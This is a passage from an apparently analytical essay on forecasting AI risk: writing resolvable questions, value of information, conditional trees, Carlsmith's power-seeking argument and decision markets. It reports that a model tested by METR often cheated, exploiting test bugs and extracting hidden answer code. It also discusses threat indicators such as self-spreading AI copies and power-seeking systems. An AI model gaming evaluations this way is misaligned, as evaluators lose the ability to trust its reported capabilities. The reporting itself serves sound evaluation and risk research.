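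The expert had not said which part of administrative life people would be locked out of, so five clauses capture more of the idea than one would. They also make the question more likely to resolve yes. Whether they make it more informative depends on what each clause would reveal.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 5 percent. She thinks the voting clause has a 4 percent chance of resolving yes, and that a yes would raise her estimate to 20 percent. On its own, this clause has a VOI of 0.009 bits. She then adds other clauses, unrelated to voting or to the disaster, with a combined 15 percent chance of a yes. The whole question now has an 18 percent chance of resolving yes, but a yes would raise her estimate only to 7.8 percent, so the VOI falls to 0.002 bits. If a yes on the extra clauses would raise her estimate as much as a yes on the voting clause, the VOI would instead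 rise to 0.056 bits.

At least one of the real clauses could resolve the question yes over something harmless. The internet clause covers restrictions on parts or functions of the internet for more than 10 percent of a population, so a country's use of AI age checks to keep children off social media might meet it. But if AI systems wrongly cut off millions of people's welfare payments, none of the five clauses would clearly apply.

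The question also requires AI systems to be "responsible" for most of these restrictions, but it is unclear whether that includes a system whose recommendations an official always approves. It names no source or resolver. To justify a no, someone would have to establish that none of the five things had happened in any country.

Asking for a forecast on each clause would show which ones matter, but it could multiply the forecasters' work by five. It takes less work to ask forecasters which clause they think is most likely to cause a yes. The resolver should also publish which clause did cause it, so that nobody responds to a yes caused by age checks as they would to one caused by a stolen election.

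Conditions joined by "and" have the opposite problem, because the question resolves no if any one of them isn't met. McCaslin and colleagues turned an expert's worry about powerful AI wrecking democracies and other institutions into a question that also requires a single system to be good at an Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question would resolve no if an AI system wrecked a democracy but was bad at the game.

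### Two scoring disputes from 2026

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different time horizons. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
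| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Suppose a question had asked whether METR would report a time horizon of at least 24 hours for any model in 2026. Forecasters could have argued for either answer. This clause would have prevented the dispute:

> This question resolves using only the 50 percent point estimate from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, with cheating counted as failure. If METR says that a model's estimate is not robust, that model cannot resolve the question yes.

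The final sentence matters more at a lower threshold. Without that sentence, a question about 8 hours would have resolved yes on the standard estimate of 11.3 hours, which METR itself doesn't trust. A serious drawback is that the sentence could prevent a yes when a model is too capable for METR to measure reliably. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements in that range unreliable. Questions about month-long projects need a different measure.

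The clause names the set of tasks because time horizons also depend on which tasks people choose and how they measure human time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's approach to mathematical programming puzzles, using the times of the five fastest human solvers as the baseline. The resulting horizons were sensitive to that choice.

A second dispute concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of them. In September 2026, the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember between steps. The model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with the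 Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

The amount of reasoning also affects scores. Astra scored from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort with the Standard harness, but at least 96.7 percent at every effort setting with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI used the 99.9 percent figure in its launch announcement. Some news reports then compared it with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage made this mistake. A question that accepted "credible media reports" could therefore have resolved on a misleading comparison. The official source, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, is also ambiguous unless the question specifies a harness, because it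 now includes both kinds of result.

For a question about whether any model will score at least 90 percent, the missing clause is:

> The question uses the highest score that ARC Prize reports from its own tests on the Semi-Private games with the Standard harness, at any reasoning effort. Scores from other harnesses or other testers do not count.

Excluding other testers matters because Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims a score of 99.95 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 percent.

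The Standard harness is the right choice for comparing models from different companies. Someone worried about what Astra can do in actual use might reasonably choose the Provider Adapter, because customers can use a model with its developer's own features. The writer has to decide whether the question is about comparing models or about what Astra can do in use.

Question writers had some warning about this scoring method. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown how much the harness could matter for GPT-5.6 Sol. Writers can't foresee every new method, but a general fallback clause would have settled both disputes. It would say that if the publisher reports several results, the question resolves on the one from the method that was the publisher's standard on the day the question opened.

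### How an indicator wears out

A well-written question can still lose its value before it resolves. The simplest way this happens is saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them. OpenAI claims that Astra has saturated ARC-AGI-3, the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath (98 percent), and ExploitBench (100 percent). We would learn almost nothing from asking whether a later model will reach 90 percent on such a test.

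Tasks can also be faulty. GPT-5.6 Sol found hidden answers that some of METR's tasks had left accessible, and this kind of flaw can make a weak model look strong. Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect. If 10 percent of the keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90 percent and misses a question's 95 percent threshold.

Developers can make a test less informative by training their models for it. If a high score once required a broad ability but now requires only practice on similar tasks, a question about that score resolving yes should change a forecaster's estimate less than it used to. This is easy to miss because the question's wording hasn't changed. Keeping the tasks secret slows this down but makes it harder for outsiders to check them for faults.

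Replacing a test that is no longer useful is expensive when the tasks are long, because people have to attempt them as well as AI systems. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, paying each $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every game completed. If a month-long research task takes 160 hours and specialists charge $100 an hour, having three specialists attempt each of 20 tasks would cost $960,000.

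*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) says that METR's test would be difficult to extend beyond its current limit of about 30 hours, and that the roughly linear relationship between human time and difficulty for AI may not hold for longer tasks. A question that allows a successor test should therefore specify who will choose the test and how to convert the old threshold. Otherwise, a new test could change the answer even if the models stayed the same.

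Using several measures protects against the failure of one. Suppose each of three tests has a 10 percent chance of a false yes and a 20 percent chance of a false no. If a yes requires two of the three, those chances fall to about 3 and 10 percent, provided the tests fail independently. The tests will probably fail together if developers train for all three. Using three tests also means maintaining three sources and giving forecasters a longer question to read.

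An expert panel can handle situations that the question writer did not foresee. McCaslin and colleagues used a panel for their question about extinction-level pathogens because nobody could safely resolve it by making such a pathogen. However, someone has to recruit and pay the panel, and forecasters must predict the experts' opinions as well as the facts. The choice of panelists can determine the answer, so the question should name them or the person who will appoint them. For AI research, a reasonable compromise is to use published tests and pay a panel only if the publisher declares the tests unreliable.

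### Automating the writing and the resolution

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch tested whether AI agents could do most of this work. They started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and had agents search the web and propose rough questions. Other agents added definitions, background and resolution criteria, producing 14,073 full questions.

Separate agents then rated each question on its quality, its lack of ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it, and a question had to earn the top rating on all three. Another agent made a quick forecast to identify trivial questions, but the researchers kept these because there were so few. After removing duplicates, they had 1,499 questions, about 11 percent of the total, all due to resolve between October and December 2025.

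Three agents using Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, and one using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 broke ties. A human forecaster then carefully resolved a random sample of 100 and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and the system had answered two questions that it should have annulled. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 9.8.

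They also estimate that 3.9 percent of the questions needed annulling, compared with about 8 percent historically on Metaculus. The interval for their estimate runs from 1.1 to 8.4 percent, so this is weak evidence that the system writes better questions than people do. Problems also had less than three months to arise, whereas questions about AI in 2030 leave much more time for tests and publishers to change. Expert forecasters who reviewed 149 of the automated questions rejected 8 percent as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

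The resolver's mistakes are particularly relevant to AI risk. It had trouble with databases and with confirming that an obscure event had not happened. The Gemini agents sometimes treated a lack of search results as proof that the answer was no, and they never annulled a question. They could therefore wrongly answer no to a question about whether a laboratory had shut down a power-seeking system, because the laboratory might not announce it. The human forecaster averaged only 13 minutes per question, so an organization tracking 20 indicators could easily have a person check every answer.

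A question can pass all these checks without being informative about AI risk. One that passed was whether the Haas team would finish the 2025 Formula 1 season with at least 55 points. It is clear, uncertain and easy to resolve, which is enough for testing forecasters. Bosse and colleagues list relevance to decisions as only a secondary quality, because it depends on who is deciding. They also told their agents to prioritize clarity and uncertainty over faithfulness to the original idea, so the agents could easily remove the part that the expert cared about.

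In *Paper-to-Forecast*, Hillebrandt (2026) used FutureSearch's tools to build a system that gives more weight to relevance. It turns claims from research papers into questions and scores them partly on their importance to decisions. Agents then look for loopholes and revise or discard flawed questions. For one paper on cybersecurity, the system reduced 75 rough questions to three. But the importance score is still a language model's rating of the topic, and neither system collects the conditional forecasts needed to calculate a question's VOI.

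## Linking several indicators to one outcome

Someone who tracks ten indicators of the same outcome can't add up the evidence from each, because some of it will overlap. She needs a record of how the indicators relate to the outcome and to one another. Forecasters use conditional pairs, question clusters and conditional trees for this.

### Pairs, clusters and trees

A conditional pair links one indicator to one outcome. Metaculus (2023) introduced the format with an example about search engines. The site's forecasters gave a 56 percent chance that Alphabet, Google's owner, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025 if Microsoft's Bing reached 5 percent of the market by March 2024, and a 44 percent chance if Bing fell short. If Bing had an even chance of reaching 5 percent, learning whether it did would have removed only about 1 percent of the uncertainty about whether Alphabet would be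 worth less than $1 trillion.

Conditional pairs are useful because two people can agree on the prospects of both Bing and Alphabet but disagree about how they are connected. But Metaculus scores only the forecast for the branch that happens, so if Bing falls short, nobody finds out whether 56 percent was a good forecast.

In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues posted their question about human extinction on the site, along with four indicators and a pair linking each indicator to extinction. Readers can see how much any one indicator would change the extinction forecast, but not how much it would change if two came true, because no pair covers two indicators at once.

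A cluster of questions can cover more of an issue than a single question can. In "A Better Crystal Ball," a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining forecasting with scenario planning, in which an organization imagines several futures and prepares for each. They wanted groups of near-term questions whose answers would show early which future was arriving. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a procedure that grew partly out of this idea. An analyst starts with a broad issue, lists the drivers that directly influence it, splits the larger drivers into sub-drivers, and chooses signals that show how each one is changing. If the issue is whether developers will keep control of advanced AI, one driver might be safety testing, a sub-driver might be the independence of the testers, and a signal might be how many leading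 developers let outsiders test their models before release.

Analysts combine the collected forecasts into a dashboard, a report or an index, which suits a senior official who would not read 30 separate forecasts. Combining them is the weak point because managers, analysts and other specialists have to judge how the forecasts interact. If three of an index's ten signals measure the same driver and all ten have equal weight, the index counts that driver three times.

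A conditional tree shows explicitly how the indicators interact. It is a simple Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each event depending on the events linked to it. The links need not be causal. The forecaster estimates the probability of the first indicator, then the probability of the second if the first occurs and if it does not, and finally the probability of the outcome for each combination of indicator results.

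With n yes-or-no indicators there are 2ⁿ paths, and the forecaster has to supply 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 probabilities, which is 7 for two indicators, 31 for four and 2,047 for ten. She can cut the 2,047 to 21 by assuming that the indicators are independent of one another once we know whether the outcome happens. But indicators of AI risk often share causes, so this assumption will often be wrong.

### A tree with two indicators

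The forecaster in the earlier example puts the risk of an AI disaster before 2050 at 5 percent and the chance of an AI-run attack on a power grid by 2030 at 20 percent. She now adds a second indicator: by 2035, an AI system will spread copies of itself that nobody manages to remove for a month. She thinks this is 40 percent likely if the grid attack has happened and 10 percent likely if it has not.

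| Grid attack | Uncontrolled copies | Chance of this path | Disaster risk on this path | Share of P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% × 40% = 8% | 30% | 2.40 points |
| Yes | No | 20% × 60% = 12% | 5% | 0.60 points |
| No | Yes | 80% × 10% = 8% | 16% | 1.28 points |
| No | No | 80% × 90% = 72% | 1% | 0.72 points |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **5.00 points** |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 5 percent, the same as her original estimate.

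She can also work out what her estimate would be after a yes on the copies alone. The copies appear on two paths with a combined probability of 16 percent, and those paths account for 3.68 percentage points of risk, so her estimate would be 3.68/16, or 23 percent.

### Why separate scores don't add up

By itself, the grid attack triples the forecaster's estimate, and the copies alone multiply it by 4.6. In the tree, both events together raise the risk sixfold, to 30 percent. Multiplying the two separate figures would overstate the increase, putting it at nearly 14-fold, to 69 percent. The copies are much more likely after a grid attack, so once she has seen the attack, their appearance gives her less new evidence.

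The overlap between two indicators can matter as much as their strength. Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 1 percent and has two indicators, each with a 20 percent chance of resolving yes, and a yes on either one doubles the risk. If the indicators are independent evidence, meaning they are unrelated once we know whether the outcome happens, two yeses raise the risk about fourfold, to 3.96 percent. If they are near duplicates, such as two newspapers' reports of the same accident, the second yes adds nothing and the risk stays at 2 percent. Each indicator alone has a VOI of 0.0015 bits. Their combined VOI is 0.0031 bits if they are independent and 0.0015 bits if they are near duplicates.

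Two questions can give overlapping information to one person and separate information to another. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, Molly Hickman and Rajashree Agrawal describe two imaginary forecasters, Arjun and Bernice. Arjun thinks governments are generally competent or generally incompetent, so once he knows how they handled one crisis, he learns little from a second. Bernice thinks competence varies from crisis to crisis, so she needs both answers. An organization that looks for duplicate questions by comparing their wording will miss this kind of overlap.

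### Choosing the next question

The VOI of a set of questions uses the same formula as for one question, but averages the forecaster's remaining uncertainty over every combination of answers:

VOI(S) = H(P(U)) − Σ P(s) × H(P(U|s))

Here S is the set and s is one combination of answers. For the tree above, this is

0.2864 − (0.08 × 0.8813 + 0.12 × 0.2864 + 0.08 × 0.6343 + 0.72 × 0.0808) = 0.0726 bits

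Separately, the grid attack is worth 0.0295 bits and the copies are worth 0.0639, which adds up to 0.0934. Together they are worth about 0.02 bits less than that because the information they provide overlaps.

To choose the next question, the forecaster calculates how much each candidate would raise the VOI of the set she already has. Suppose she has chosen the question about copies, and the candidates for second place are the grid attack and whether two leading developers will have stopped allowing outside safety tests by 2030. She thinks such a stop is 30 percent likely and would raise the disaster risk to 10 percent, and she regards it as independent of the evidence from the copies.

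| Question | VOI alone | VOI added to the copies question |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled copies | 0.0639 bits | already chosen |
| Grid attack | 0.0295 bits | 0.0087 bits |
| End of outside testing | 0.0147 bits | 0.0126 bits |

On its own, the grid attack question scores twice as high as the testing question, but the testing question is the better addition. A funder who picked the top two questions from a list ranked by individual score would choose the wrong pair.

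The forecaster should repeat the calculation as questions resolve. The copies question is worth 0.085 bits if she learns that the grid attack happened and 0.033 bits if she learns that it did not. She might therefore wait until 2030 before paying for careful monitoring of the copies.

Adding one question at a time can miss questions that are informative only in combination. Suppose one of two companies is careless about safety. Each is equally likely to be the careless one, and each is equally likely to lead in AI in 2030. The risk of disaster is 9 percent if the careless company leads and 1 percent if the other does. Learning only which company leads leaves the risk at 5 percent, and so does learning only which is careless. Each question alone has a VOI of zero, but together they have a VOI of 0.028 bits, almost as much as the grid attack. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the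 very best questions combine several conditions, and ten of the 25 alignment questions from their interviews combined themes in ways that no platform question did. Testing every pair of candidates would catch cases like the two-company example, but with 13 candidates that means testing 78 pairs.

### When an indicator is evidence of something else

A single question can also combine two facts that a forecaster needs to separate. Learning that the world will lack aligned advanced AI in 2070 would worry the experts but reassure the superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this may be because the superforecasters took it to mean that there would be no advanced AI of any kind.

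If so, the groups could fully agree on how dangerous misaligned AI is. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk of extinction is 1 percent if there is no advanced AI in 2070, 3 percent if there is aligned advanced AI, and 20 percent if there is misaligned advanced AI. They also agree that aligned advanced AI is 60 percent likely, so both give a yes a 40 percent chance. Of that 40 percent, the skeptic assigns 38 to no advanced AI and 2 to misaligned AI, while the worried forecaster assigns 10 and 30. A yes would lower the skeptic's estimate of the risk from 2.6 to 2.0 percent and raise the worried forecaster's from 7.9 to 15.3 percent.

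In a tree with separate branches for whether advanced AI exists and whether it is aligned, both forecasters would move to 20 percent if they learned of misaligned AI.

### The sixteen-scenario survey

McCaslin and colleagues built one full tree from real forecasts. In early 2024, they asked the superforecasters about four of their highest-scoring questions, on AI restricting people's lives, extinction-level pathogens, a million deaths caused by AI, and the shutdown of a power-seeking system. These questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, or scenarios. Seven of the eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each scenario and the risk of extinction if it happened. They could see their earlier answers and the overall risk their new ones implied. Because this took so much work, the experts weren't asked to do it, and nobody knows how much their favorite questions overlap.

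If all four events happened, the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk would rise 10.7-fold, from 0.94 percent to about 10 percent. If none did, it would fall to 0.3 times its current level. In a simpler version with only the pathogens and the million deaths, the chance of both is 2.82 percent. If both happened, the estimate would rise to 6.21 percent.

The averages from the earlier survey, in which the superforecasters rated each question separately, would have been a very poor guide to these results. Multiplying the four average relative risks gives an increase of about 1,400-fold, which would put the risk of extinction well above 100 percent. Overlap between the questions explains part of the difference, as do extreme individual answers, which greatly raise an average of ratios.

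The starting figure of 0.94 percent is surprising because the superforecasters' average in July 2023 was 0.25 percent. Five of the seven had not changed their estimates. One had gone from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and another from 1 to 4.2 percent. McCaslin and colleagues say that these increases may have been caused by events in the intervening months or by thinking through the scenarios.

Part of the increase comes from how the estimates were averaged. Based on the published figures, a plain average of the seven people's own estimates can't be higher than about 0.8 percent. The 0.94 percent comes from averaging the probabilities of the scenarios and the risks within them separately, then combining the two. This can inflate the result. For example, suppose one forecaster thinks a scenario is 1 percent likely and carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and another thinks it is 39 percent likely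 and carries no risk. On average, they think the scenario adds 0.1 points to the risk of extinction. But averaging first makes the scenario 20 percent likely with a 10 percent risk, which adds 2 points.

The rest of the increase is real, but it comes from two people. News about AI could explain it, though the other five didn't change their estimates over the same months. The exercise itself could also have raised estimates. It may have made people notice dangers they had neglected, which is the purpose of a tree. Or people may have been reluctant to enter very small numbers in any of the 16 boxes. Someone who puts extinction at 0.1 percent but never enters less than 0.5 percent will end up with an overall estimate at least five times too high.

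The evidence doesn't strongly favor either explanation. An easy way to test them would have been to ask some of the superforecasters for a new overall estimate before showing them the scenarios. Until someone does this, the comparisons between branches are probably more useful than the 0.94 percent figure.

### Multiplying many steps

Some arguments about AI risk follow one path through a tree and ignore the others. The best-known example is by Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming that the earlier ones were true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, and Carlsmith reported their answers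 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
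| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

Critics call this kind of reasoning the multi-stage fallacy and think it makes the risk look too small. Carlsmith sets out three ways this could happen, one of which is that people may not really imagine that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones. In the invented tree, the copies are 40 percent likely after a grid attack but only 16 percent likely overall. A forecaster who used the second figure by mistake would give both events together a 3.2 percent chance instead of 8 percent.

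People may also avoid probabilities near 100 percent. If an argument has ten steps that are each 99 percent likely, the conclusion is about 90 percent likely. Someone who never goes above 90 percent for any step would put the conclusion at about 35 percent.

Finally, the disaster may happen even if a premise is false. The path with both a grid attack and uncontrolled copies accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the forecaster's 5 percent risk, so counting only this path would miss more than half of the risk. Carlsmith accepts this point and calls his own 5 percent estimate a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for other routes to a catastrophe from power-seeking AI. By May 2022, his overall estimate had risen above 10 percent.

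He replies to the other two points that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that a direct estimate can hide how many. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gave about 5 percent. He acknowledges that this is a weak check, because he already knew the longer version and was trying to be consistent.

When the superforecasters gave a probability for the whole argument, their median was 1 percent, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. This looks like better evidence for the objection, but using medians can produce such a gap by itself. Suppose three people rate two premises at 90 and 10 percent, 10 and 90 percent, and 10 and 10 percent. Multiplying each person's ratings gives 9, 9 and 1 percent, with a median of 9 percent. The median for each premise is 10 percent, and multiplying those medians gives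 1 percent. To measure the bias, an analyst would have to compare each person's product with the same person's direct estimate. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters in its survey whether the two differed.

The direction of the bias also depends on which outcome the analyst breaks into steps. If survival requires five things to go right and each is 90 percent likely, the chance of survival is only 59 percent, so an analyst who is reluctant to go above 90 percent for any step will overstate the risk. Forecasters in the sixteen-scenario survey could also overstate the risk, because they were adding up many small risks instead of multiplying many probabilities.

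The fallacy explains little of the disagreement between Carlsmith and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares assigned probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent to the premises in the three-premise version. They multiply to 77 percent, which he thinks is still a bit too low, partly because of the fallacy. But Carlsmith's 5 percent and Soares's 77 percent both come from three premises, so the number of steps can't explain the gap between them. Soares's first figure is only 1.3 times Carlsmith's. His second, on the difficulty of building safe systems, is 2.7 times as high, and his third, on whether unsafe ones would disempower humanity, is 4.75 times as high.

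The superforecasters' probability that the first three premises all hold is twice Carlsmith's, but their probability that the last three also hold, given the first three, is about 50 times lower than his. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly, or that safe systems are hard to build, would therefore do little to settle this disagreement. Better indicators would show whether people can stop a system that has begun to do serious damage. Forecasts can't resolve the final premise because, as Carlsmith points out, whether losing power to AI would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question.

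### The structure or the number

Hickman and Agrawal care more about this kind of comparison than about the final probability. They think a single number shows too little of what each person believes when experts disagree about how a new technology will affect society. They propose that people draw their own trees and then forecast on each other's. Soares did roughly this with Carlsmith's premises.

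His comments also show the limits of using someone else's tree. Soares used his own, broader concept of a dangerous system instead of Carlsmith's definition, and warned that this difference might explain some of their apparent disagreement. Hickman and Agrawal call such basic concepts primitives, and think that people who disagree often have different ones. If so, people who disagree should compare definitions before they look for evidence.

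Carlsmith's results support giving less weight to the final number. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. But an agency that acts when a risk crosses a set threshold still needs a probability, and a diagram without numbers can't show which indicators overlap. The agency could recalculate the tree with low and high values on each branch, then spend its forecasting budget on the branches where that change moves the total across the threshold.

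## Forecasting what a policy would change

An agency that knows how its indicators relate to a disaster still needs to know how much each policy would reduce the risk before it can choose one. The usual tool is a policy-conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if a government or company adopts a policy, or if it doesn't.

These forecasts are easy to misread because the same question can have two meanings. "How likely is an AI disaster if the government requires licenses for advanced AI?" may mean what share of the futures in which the government requires licenses contain a disaster. The answer to that is an evidential conditional. The question may also mean how likely a disaster would be if the government were to require licenses, starting from the world as it is. The answer to that is a causal conditional. The two can differ even on whether the risk is higher or lower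 with licensing than without it.

### A helpful policy that looks harmful

In a hypothetical case, forecasters think they are equally likely to be living in a dangerous world or a calm one. A policy would halve the chance of harm in either world. Governments are much more likely to adopt it when they see danger.

| | Dangerous world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the policy | 10% | 1% |
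| Harm with the policy | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the government adopts it | 80% | 10% |

Of every 100 possible worlds, 45 have the policy, and 40 of those are dangerous. The chance of harm with the policy is therefore (40 × 5% + 5 × 0.5%) / 45, or 4.5 percent. Of the 55 worlds without the policy, only 10 are dangerous, so the chance of harm is (10 × 10% + 45 × 1%) / 55, or 2.6 percent. Comparing the two figures would suggest that the policy makes harm much more likely.

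To find the policy's effect, we have to compare all 100 worlds with the policy to the same 100 without it. The probability of harm is 2.75 percent with the policy and 5.5 percent without it. Statisticians write the evidential probability as P(harm | policy) and the causal one as P(harm | do(policy)), where "do" means that someone sets the policy regardless of what would have led to it.

An insurer who reads that the government has adopted the policy should raise her estimate of harm from 3.5 to 4.5 percent, because the news suggests that the government has seen danger. But the government can't use the 4.5 percent figure to decide whether to adopt the policy.

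The bias can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose the policy has no effect, but governments adopt it in 80 percent of calm worlds and 10 percent of dangerous ones. This might happen because competent regulators both like the policy and keep their countries safe in other ways. Harm would then be 2 percent likely with the policy and 8.4 percent likely without it.

### Four remedies

The cheapest remedy is to tell forecasters to hold everything else equal. Taken literally, this is a bad instruction, because a licensing rule works by changing what developers do, and a forecaster who holds their behavior equal has removed the effect she is supposed to estimate. What should stay equal is everything up to the moment of the decision. One way to get this across is to describe a lottery:

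> Suppose that on March 1, 2027 the government uses an unpredictable lottery to decide whether to require licenses for advanced AI. What is the probability of an AI disaster by the end of 2030 if the lottery results in a license requirement? What is the probability if it does not?

Nobody can check whether forecasters followed the instruction. If half of them answered the causal question in the invented case and half answered the evidential one, their average forecasts would be 3.6 percent with the policy and 4.1 percent without it, so a policy that halves harm would appear to reduce it by about a tenth. The researcher can also ask each forecaster whether learning that the policy had been adopted would change her view of how dangerous the world already was. If it would, her causal and evidential forecasts differ, and she should give both.

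Another remedy is to build a tree that branches first on the state of the world and then on the policy. Forecasters estimate how likely a dangerous world is, then how likely harm is in each world with and without the policy. The analyst weights these harm estimates by the overall chance of each world, which is 50 percent here, and gets the correct risks of 2.75 percent with the policy and 5.5 percent without it.

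This works only if the first branch captures whatever drives both adoption and harm. Forecasters can't observe "danger", so the researcher would have to use a sign of it, such as a serious accident. Suppose such an accident has happened in 70 percent of dangerous worlds and 20 percent of calm ones. Making the same correction with the accident in place of danger gives a 4.3 percent chance of harm with the policy and 3.2 percent without it, so the policy still looks harmful. The sign must also come before the policy decision. If the policy works by preventing accidents, a forecaster who assumes the same number of accidents either way will miss the benefit.

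A third approach is to ask just before the decision, when forecasters know most of what the government knows. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that causal and conditional estimates differ only when the decision depends on information that forecasters lack. If everyone could see that the world was dangerous, the forecasts would be 5 percent with the policy and 10 percent without it, and the difference between them would be the policy's effect.

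In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a 2025 reply to a critic, Hanson adds that people who share the decision-maker's information should be free to take part, and that officials should announce the timing of a decision shortly before they make it.

But a government may have seen a classified report that nobody else has, in which case the misleading 4.5 and 2.6 percent would persist until the eve of the vote. AI companies also know things about their unreleased models that outside forecasters don't. And a forecast made on the eve of a vote comes too late to help draft the law.

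The last remedy is to make some decisions at random. In Hanson's version, the decision-maker rolls two dice and, on a double one (a 1 in 36 chance), flips a coin to decide whether to adopt the policy. Forecasters answer only for the cases decided by coin flip, so the policy's adoption is not evidence about the state of the world.

Those cases need separate forecasts. Suppose the government in the invented case decided by coin flip 5 percent of the time. Forecasters who didn't separate those decisions from the rest would still put the chance of harm at 4.4 percent with the policy and 2.8 percent without it. About two-fifths of all decisions would have to be made by coin flip before the policy stopped looking harmful.

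Randomly stopping a few policies that a government was about to adopt may be more acceptable than randomly imposing ones it had rejected. In the invented case, the probability of harm would be 4.5 percent if adoption went ahead and 9 percent if the random draw stopped it. This comparison is fair for a government about to act, but stopping adoption leaves some of the most dangerous worlds unprotected. For smaller harms, a regulator could randomly choose which companies to inspect first, but this isn't possible for a catastrophe that would affect everyone at once.

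### Decision markets and their incentives

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. A decision market has one such market for each option and refunds the bets on the options the decision-maker doesn't choose. In his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, Hanson used the example of moving troops. One market prices the chance of war if the troops move, another prices it if they stay, and the government compares the two. He listed decision selection bias, his name for the problem in the invented case, as a potential difficulty. He also proposed futarchy, a form of government in which such markets choose policies.

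Refunds create a further problem when the forecasts determine the decision. Suppose an agency will adopt whichever of two safeguards has the better forecast. The market gives safeguard A a 70 percent chance of preventing an accident and safeguard B 50 percent. A trader knows that A's figure is right and that B's true chance is 65 percent. The market pays her according to how much she reduces the squared error of the adopted safeguard's forecast.

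If she honestly raises B to 65 percent, the agency still adopts A, and she earns nothing because she had nothing to correct in A's forecast. If she raises B to 71 percent, the agency adopts B, the worse safeguard. She expects to profit because she expects her change to reduce the squared error by (0.65 − 0.50)² − (0.71 − 0.65)², or 0.0189.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that when a decision-maker always chooses the option with the best forecast, traders can gain by exaggerating the prospects of an inferior option. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains why. Only the chosen option's forecast can be checked against an outcome, so an ordinary scoring rule does not make honest forecasting the best strategy.

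In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues worked out a solution in which the decision-maker gives every option some chance of selection and scales up the payment for unlikely choices. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) also requires that every option have some chance of selection. If the agency has a 1 percent chance of adopting B, it multiplies the payment on B by 100. The trader's expected payment then no longer depends on which safeguard is likely to be chosen. She should report honestly on B because she expects 0.0225 from the honest report and 0.0189 from the exaggerated one.

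To keep forecasters honest in this way, the agency must sometimes adopt an option that it believes is worse. It can make the chance of this as small as it likes, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that tiny chances make payments highly variable and expose the decision-maker to large losses in the worst case. The paper proposes scoring experts instead on a proxy for each option's consequences that can be observed whichever option is chosen. An agency could test both safeguards on simulated accidents, pay forecasters for predicting the test results, and then adopt the better safeguard every time. How well this works depends on how closely the simulations match real accidents, so the agency still has to choose a good indicator.

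An unpaid survey whose answers nobody has promised to follow avoids the incentive to exaggerate, but its respondents may still estimate what they would expect to happen if they learned the policy had been adopted, rather than what the policy would change.

### Can anyone read a conditional price causally?

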